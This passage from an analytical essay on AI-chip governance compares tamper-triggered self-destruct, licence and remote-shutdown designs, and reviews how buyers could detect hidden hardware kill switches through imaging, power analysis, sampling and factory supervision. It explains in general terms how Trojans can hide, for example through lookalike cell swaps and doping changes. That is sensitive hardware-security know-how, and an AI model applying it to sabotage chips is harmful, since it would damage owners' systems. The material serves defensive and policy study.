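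Chips already shut down if they overheat when cooling fails. This would also help against an attacker who uses malicious firmware to overheat them, but the shutdown has to be built into hardware so that the firmware can't turn it off. Chips need a similar hardware cut-off for excessive voltage. An attacker could then cause an outage but not permanent damage.

The independent sensors that Petrie and Aarne suggest make an intruder's job harder, but a saboteur has to fool only one of them to trigger destruction. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree would make sabotage harder, but an intruder would then need to disable only two. A sensible compromise would be to let a broken mesh trigger destruction by itself, since a mesh is hard to break from a distance, and to require a second sign of attack before acting on a high temperature.

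Petrie and colleagues faced a similar trade-off in their 2024 report. Using several guarantee processors from different manufacturers could protect against a hidden flaw in one of them, but it might also make it more likely that a single compromised processor could sabotage the chip. They suggested that three processors could settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote.

### Five designs compared

The strength of the argument depends on what a manufacturer builds around the trigger. The table assumes that the tamper circuit has fixed limits unless otherwise noted, that the safety cut-off works, and that the owner can replace the batteries.

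| Design | Who can stop the chip? | When? | Can the owner prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tamper circuit alone | Someone who physically attacks it | During the attack | Yes, by guarding the chip, apart from false alarms |
| Updatable tamper circuit | Also whoever signs its updates | After the owner installs a harmful update | Yes, by refusing updates, unless they are compulsory |
| Tamper circuit guarding a licence | Also the authoriser, by not renewing | When the licence runs out, or sooner if the chip loses its allowance in a power cut | Only by satisfying the authoriser |
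| Tamper circuit guarding a remote shutdown | Also anyone who can sign a stop command | When the command arrives | Only by blocking the command |
| Tamper circuit guarding attestation only | Someone who physically attacks it | During the attack | Yes, by guarding the chip, though others may refuse to deal with it |

The argument works for a fixed tamper circuit, whether it stands alone or guards only attestation. It works for an updatable circuit only if the owner can inspect and refuse updates. It fails for the other two designs.

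An expiring licence is probably worse for a careful owner than a remote shutdown, because the owner can block a stop command by keeping the chips offline, but the licence will still expire. An owner who rents out chips over the internet is less safe from a stop command, because it might arrive hidden in a customer's encrypted data.

A licence would give its issuer less power over a chip's owner if any one of several states could issue it. Aarne and Petrie propose this arrangement, in which a chip would stop only if all of those states refused. If the issuers included both the United States and China, a country that had fallen out with one could get a licence from the other. A country that was breaking the rules could do the same, which would make the licence a weaker check on dangerous uses of AI.

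Exporters and buyers will probably want different designs. A fixed tamper circuit does little to stop a smuggler who never opens the chip, so exporters have good reason to add a licence or a location check, and buyers have equally good reason to refuse one.

Some governments might want the leverage. Aarne and Petrie describe a "mutual veto", in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power through licences. They don't expect anyone to use it regularly, but it would be meant to help states that are behind in AI persuade the leading states to slow down or share their technology. Chips that nobody could disable remotely would not provide this leverage.

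### A limit that nobody can use as a threat

A government can object to a chip's rules even if nobody can use them to threaten it. For example, a chip might have a permanent cap on the size of training runs, enforced by a fixed circuit inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. No foreign official could change the cap or switch off the chip, so none could use it to blackmail the owner. But the owner still couldn't train a larger model, even if voters elected a new government that had promised to do so.

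A permanent cap enforced by the chip itself would constrain a state without coercing it, and the argument from the tamper trigger doesn't address that constraint. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that states could see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. Ansari contrasts remote disablement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of its member states and can't disable those facilities remotely. A chip that enforced a permanent cap would go further than the agency in one respect, because a state couldn't withdraw its consent later.

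Making the cap adjustable would reduce the constraint but bring back the threat of coercion, because a foreign authority that can raise the cap can demand something in return. A fixed cap would leave the owner stuck with a guess made when the chip was designed. If the owner's needs doubled every year, a cap set at ten times their current level would start to limit the owner after a little over three years.

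Consent and a time limit make such a rule easier to accept. Under FlexHEG's binding commitments, an owner could adopt a cap for two years and then decide whether to renew it. Consent means less if every leading chip comes with the same cap installed, because a country must then accept it or do without the best chips. No change to the trigger can remove that pressure, because it comes before the sale.

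Accepting a constraint can also make a country harder to coerce. Aarne and Petrie describe a way for one state to share an AI model with another so that the recipient can run it privately on its own FlexHEG chips, but can't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The supplier can't take the model back. Dalrymple contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which customers use a model over the internet and the supplier can cut them off. A country that depends on a foreign model might reasonably prefer irrevocable access, even if it is more restricted.

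A binding rule would constrain countries that import all their AI chips more than those that make their own, though. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that makes its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without the restrictions. An importing country would have to find a supplier willing to sell it unrestricted ones.

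## How could a suspicious buyer check that there is no hidden trigger?

A tamper circuit with fixed limits protects its owner from foreign orders only if the finished chip matches its description. A manufacturer could promise such a circuit and secretly add a second way to trigger it. Nvidia's denials about the H20 showed that a promise does little to reassure a buyer who already distrusts the seller. The buyer has to confirm for itself that there is no second trigger, which is difficult because the chip destroys itself when someone opens it.

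A hardware Trojan is a secret, malicious change to a chip's circuits. It usually has a trigger, which waits for some signal, and a payload, which does the damage. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, gives a kill switch as an example of a payload.

A self-destruct mechanism makes it easier to hide a kill switch in a chip. A saboteur has to add both a trigger and a way of stopping the chip to an ordinary design, but a self-disabling chip already contains antifuses or capacitors that can ruin it, and the buyer expects to find them. The saboteur needs to add only a small trigger and a connection to create the kill switch that the design is supposed to exclude.

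Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a hidden trigger. If the trigger is activated by one particular 128-bit code, a tester trying a billion codes a second would need roughly 10²² years to try all of the approximately 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. The buyer therefore has to examine how the chip is built as well as how it behaves.

### What a published design can show

A hidden trigger can get into a chip during design or manufacturing. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) distinguishes between a designer who hides a function in the plans and a factory that departs from them. Publishing the design helps with the first problem, because outside experts can check the plans for anything that shouldn't be there.

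A buyer can check some components better than others. Aarne and Petrie think reviewers could check the guarantee processor's logic and firmware fairly well after someone else has designed them. They are less confident about the enclosure, because physical security is a less developed science and reviewers can't prove mathematically that a mesh has no weak spot.

Experts can also read a design and miss a flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest having rival states design the critical parts together and justify every choice to each other. If the tamper circuit had an unused input, for example, someone would have to explain why.

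Software can help reviewers search, but published success rates may overstate how well it would work on a buyer's chip. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, tested programs that look for Trojans in design files. One program scored 0.95 after training on other versions of the same circuits, where 1 means it found every Trojan component and raised no false alarms. On unfamiliar circuits, its score fell to 0.46 and it found only 55% of the Trojan components. A buyer's chip would also be unfamiliar, though the exact figures may not carry over to other designs because the test covered just five families of circuits.

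The largest gap in the FlexHEG plan is that the AI chip's own design could stay secret. Petrie and Aarne favour a separate guarantee processor partly because its designers could publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. In one version, the guarantee processor monitors only what goes in and out of the AI chip. That may be enough to check a limit on training, but it doesn't help a buyer who fears a shutdown, because the AI chip could contain its own trigger.

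Antifuses would make a hidden trigger harder to rule out, since they and their wiring would run all through a chip whose design is unpublished. Capacitors outside the silicon would be easier to check, because an inspector could trace every wire leading to them.

A self-contained tamper circuit also makes the search easier, because inspectors can look for a connection that shouldn't exist instead of a hidden behaviour in millions of lines of logic. They have to check the power supply too, because researchers have designed Trojans that respond to its fluctuations (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017, *A Touch of Evil*). A circuit diagram shows only the connections the designers intended, so somebody still has to inspect the chip itself.

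### Comparing a chip with its plans

In 2023 Puschner and colleagues tried this on four chips. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so they altered the plans instead, making 40 small changes. They then ground and etched the chips, took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope, and had an algorithm look for differences without telling it where the changes were. It found 37 of the 40, according to innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. (A cell is a small standard block of transistors that performs one logical operation.)

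All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. It wasn't clear whether the pictures were too blurry or some cells simply look alike. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same pictures to find out. Its method compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections in each cell. It builds a model of each cell type from 50 examples, then flags any cell that looks more like another type than the one specified in the plans.

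They tested it on the 24 changes that swapped one cell for another:

| Process | Swaps | Found in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 6 | 343 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 planted swaps, although on the 65 nm chip it often mistook bright specks for vias. This doesn't show that it would catch every swap, because whoever planted these hadn't chosen cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells on the 28 nm chip that do different jobs but have identical via patterns. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. They call these "invisible inversions", and neither method could reliably tell the paired cells apart.

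To show the danger, they swapped two such cells in the 28 nm plans for a small open-source processor, which would make it treat every program as fully privileged. They didn't manufacture the altered processor. A Trojan that waited for a secret trigger would need considerably more swaps, which would give inspectors more to find.

Designers can remedy this early on by leaving the nine lookalike cell types out of the design. In this case, that made area, speed and power each less than 0.05% worse. The factory could still insert one of those cells, but the cell would no longer resemble the one it replaced. A buyer could make leaving out these cell types a condition of purchase.

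An AI chip would be much harder to check than these chips. The inspected area in the 2023 study was about two square millimetres, and a B200 has roughly 800 times as much silicon. Its features are also much smaller, and Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink. At the 2023 rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000. If an analyst spent a minute on each, checking one chip would take almost three working years.

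Some changes don't show up in such pictures. A factory can alter a transistor's behaviour by changing its doping, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, without changing its visible structure. Special imaging can reveal this, but Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging a whole chip this way to be costly and difficult, and they left doping attacks out of their study.

A manufacturer could make the tamper circuit much easier to inspect by putting it on a small separate chip, made with an older process that inspectors can image well, but the AI chip itself would still be hard to inspect.

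Imaging also requires a trusted reference, such as the manufacturer's layout, and a buyer without one can learn little from the pictures. Interpretation without a reference becomes subjective and prone to error, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026).

### Tests that leave the chip working

A buyer can't use electron microscopy on the chips it intends to run, because the process destroys them. A gentler method is to photograph the circuitry through the back of the chip, which works because silicon is transparent to infrared light. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, did this with a lightly modified digital camera while the chips were still mounted in a product. The pictures show features down to about a micron, which is far too coarse for individual transistors but might reveal an extra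 block of circuitry. On an AI chip, the inspector would have to take the picture before anyone fitted the cooling plate and enclosure.

Another approach is to measure the chip's power use, since the added circuits of a Trojan draw a little current even while dormant. *PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) trained an AI model to recognise this in power recordings. When the Trojan was dormant, the model classified 89.6% of recordings correctly, ranging from 77% for the hardest Trojan to 100% for the easiest.

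A buyer couldn't expect the same result. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate model for each of eight known Trojans, and a buyer has no recordings of the Trojan it fears. Each test also used a single reprogrammable chip. When they simulated differences between chips, accuracy fell to 80% at the highest setting. All eight Trojans were built to leak keys, and the easiest ones to find contained circuits that ran even before the Trojan was triggered. A kill switch that stayed inactive until it received its code might be harder to detect.

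A hidden trigger may also be too small for this type of measurement to detect. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the limit at Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip. On a chip with 50 billion transistors, that means at least 5 million transistors, while a circuit that recognises a 128-bit code needs perhaps a few thousand. Methods have improved since 2015, but detecting such a circuit would take about a thousand times more sensitivity than the 2015 limit.

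### Examining one device in a thousand

Because the best examinations destroy the device, inspectors have to rely on samples. If they take one finished device in 1,000 at random, as Aarne and Petrie propose, and 1,000 devices contain a hidden trigger, the chance of picking at least one is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

This assumes that the examination always finds the flaw. If it finds the flaw in only half the affected devices it examines, the chance drops:

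| Compromised devices | Examination always finds the flaw | Finds it half the time | Never finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 92% | 0% |

The last column matters most. If the trigger is made of cells that look exactly like the right ones, inspectors will miss it in every sample, so taking more samples won't help.

Sampling works well against a hidden trigger because a government that wants to cripple a fleet of 100,000 chips has to compromise a large part of it. It works less well against a spy who wants to steal a model, since the spy may need only one compromised chip, which sampling would probably miss. Even 5,000 compromised chips would let the government disable only 5% of the fleet, and a random sample of 100 chips would almost certainly include one of them. At $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost $3 million, or 0.1%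 of the price of the fleet, plus the cost of examining it. The buyer should choose the sample itself, after delivery, so that the seller can't arrange for the inspectors to receive only clean chips.

Aarne and Petrie propose three kinds of test on the samples. Inspectors would feed the devices large amounts of unusual input and watch for unexpected behaviour. They would attack the enclosure to confirm that the device disables itself. They would also image the chips, perhaps only some of them because of the expense.

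The second test mainly benefits whoever wants the chip's rules to hold. If the chip destroys itself when drilled, the tamper response works, but something else might also trigger it. The buyer can still use the test to check whether the chip's limits match the published ones. If the published limit is 110 °C and a sample dies at 60 °C, the sample does not match the published design.

The tests can interfere with each other. Opening a finished device for imaging may set off the self-destruct mechanism and destroy the evidence. Inspectors could take chips from the production line before the enclosure goes on, but they would then miss anything added later. They probably need samples from both stages.

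### Supervising the factory

Designers can try to leave no room in a chip's layout for anyone to insert a trigger, which would give a buyer less to find, but this hasn't been enough so far. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to secure layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

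Aarne and Petrie propose putting inspectors in the factory, with someone from each major bloc on site at all times. The factory would also have cameras, and its staff would undergo background checks. Some machines might require an international representative's authorisation before producing a different design. A separate organisation would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to testing sites at random. Intelligence agencies would be invited to try to corrupt the process and rewarded if they succeeded.

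An attacker would have to get past several of these layers to plant a trigger. Aarne and Petrie consider this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. But they designed the closest supervision for guarantee processors, which are fairly simple and could come from a dedicated factory. AI chips need the most advanced factories, whose owners make chips for many customers and guard their methods closely. Supervision also comes too late for chips that already exist. Petrie and colleagues accept that an early system built on such chips would not be entirely trustworthy.

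The last step is to allocate devices to customers at random. Suppose 5,000 of a million devices contain a trigger. A saboteur who could choose where they went could send all 5,000 to one country. Under random allocation, a country that bought 100,000 devices would receive about 500 with the trigger, too few to do much harm.

Random allocation helps when only a few devices have the trigger, because it spreads them out. It doesn't help if every device has the trigger, because the saboteur could then pick targets by serial number. But a trigger that common would turn up in a sample, provided the inspectors can recognise it.

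### Parts from rival blocs

States that can't agree on a trusted manufacturer might each supply part of the device. Aarne and Petrie describe two guarantee processors, one from each of two blocs, that do the same work. The device locks if their outputs differ, so neither bloc can use a secret flaw in its own processor to get a forbidden computation approved.

Using one processor from each bloc protects the rules but not the buyer's access to the chip. Either bloc could lock the device by making its processor give a wrong answer, so there are two possible kill switches instead of one. Adding a third processor and taking a majority vote would help if all three came from parties that wouldn't collude.

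Mavroudis and colleagues faced the same problem with Myst, a security module they built from 120 chips. Each chip in a group holds only a share of a secret key, so the key stays safe as long as one chip in the group is honest. But they assume that an attacker can order malicious chips to stop working. If every chip in the group has to contribute its share, one stopped chip can hold up the rest.

Using two tamper circuits requires a similar choice. If either circuit can destroy the chip, one hidden trigger is enough to destroy it. If both must activate, a hidden trigger in one can't destroy the chip, but an intruder can prevent its destruction by disabling just one circuit. The second arrangement works well against thieves, but it fails when the chip's rules are meant to restrain the owner, because the owner's bloc could supply a circuit that never activates.

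Nesting two enclosures, each made by a different bloc, has the same problem, because both makers could hide a trigger if both enclosures can destroy the chip. One solution would be to let only the inner enclosure destroy the chip and have the outer one record damage for inspectors.

If each bloc instead builds the enclosures for its rival's chips, it has a reason to make them strong, but it might also leave itself a secret way in. Aarne and Petrie think the chips' owner could deal with many such weaknesses by keeping the builder away from the chips.

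A suspicious buyer would not let a rival build the guarantee processor. The processor receives licences, updates and data from outside, so its maker could exploit a deliberate flaw remotely. For instance, a flaw in the licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict a rival bloc's chips in unexpected ways.

A tamper-responsive enclosure could also contain a hidden receiver that lets its builder destroy the chips remotely. An enclosure built by a rival is safest when its electronics are simple enough for the owner to examine completely and the owner can test samples until they break.

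### Secrecy and openness

All these checks require the manufacturer to disclose a lot, and makers of secure enclosures have reasons not to, since someone who knows where the conductors run has a better idea of where to drill. IBM explained much of its thinking about the 4758, but Petrie and Aarne found little public information about the tamper protection in the level 4 devices on sale in 2025. They suggest that manufacturers rely on secrecy because attackers have more of an advantage in hardware security than in cryptography.

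Bellemare takes the opposite view and applies Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a security system should still work after the enemy has obtained it. Cryptographers follow this by publishing the method and keeping only the key secret. Similarly, an enclosure's general design could be public while its mesh layout, which is random in each device, stays unknown.

Random layouts make inspection harder because no two devices would match the same reference image. The designer could limit the variation to the mesh and keep the tamper circuit identical in every device. Inspectors could then check that the circuit exactly matches the reference. For the mesh, they would only need to check that it followed the rules for generating it.

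Secrecy is also less useful when the likely attackers are states that take part in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie argue that these states would know how factory supervision worked anyway, so publishing the details would mostly help independent experts find mistakes. The same argument applies to an enclosure that rival states have designed together, but it is weaker for a commercial enclosure meant to keep out thieves, who wouldn't otherwise see the plans.

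A manufacturer could compromise by showing the full design only to the buyer's experts. Petrie and colleagues expect major powers to do something like this, with each side's specialists reviewing the documents and source code. A large country could insist on this access, but a smaller one might lack both the specialists and the bargaining power, and would have to rely on an ally's inspection. Aarne and Petrie argue that outside countries could also trust a device with duplicate components from two rival blocs if they believed the blocs would not collude, though either bloc might still be able to lock it.
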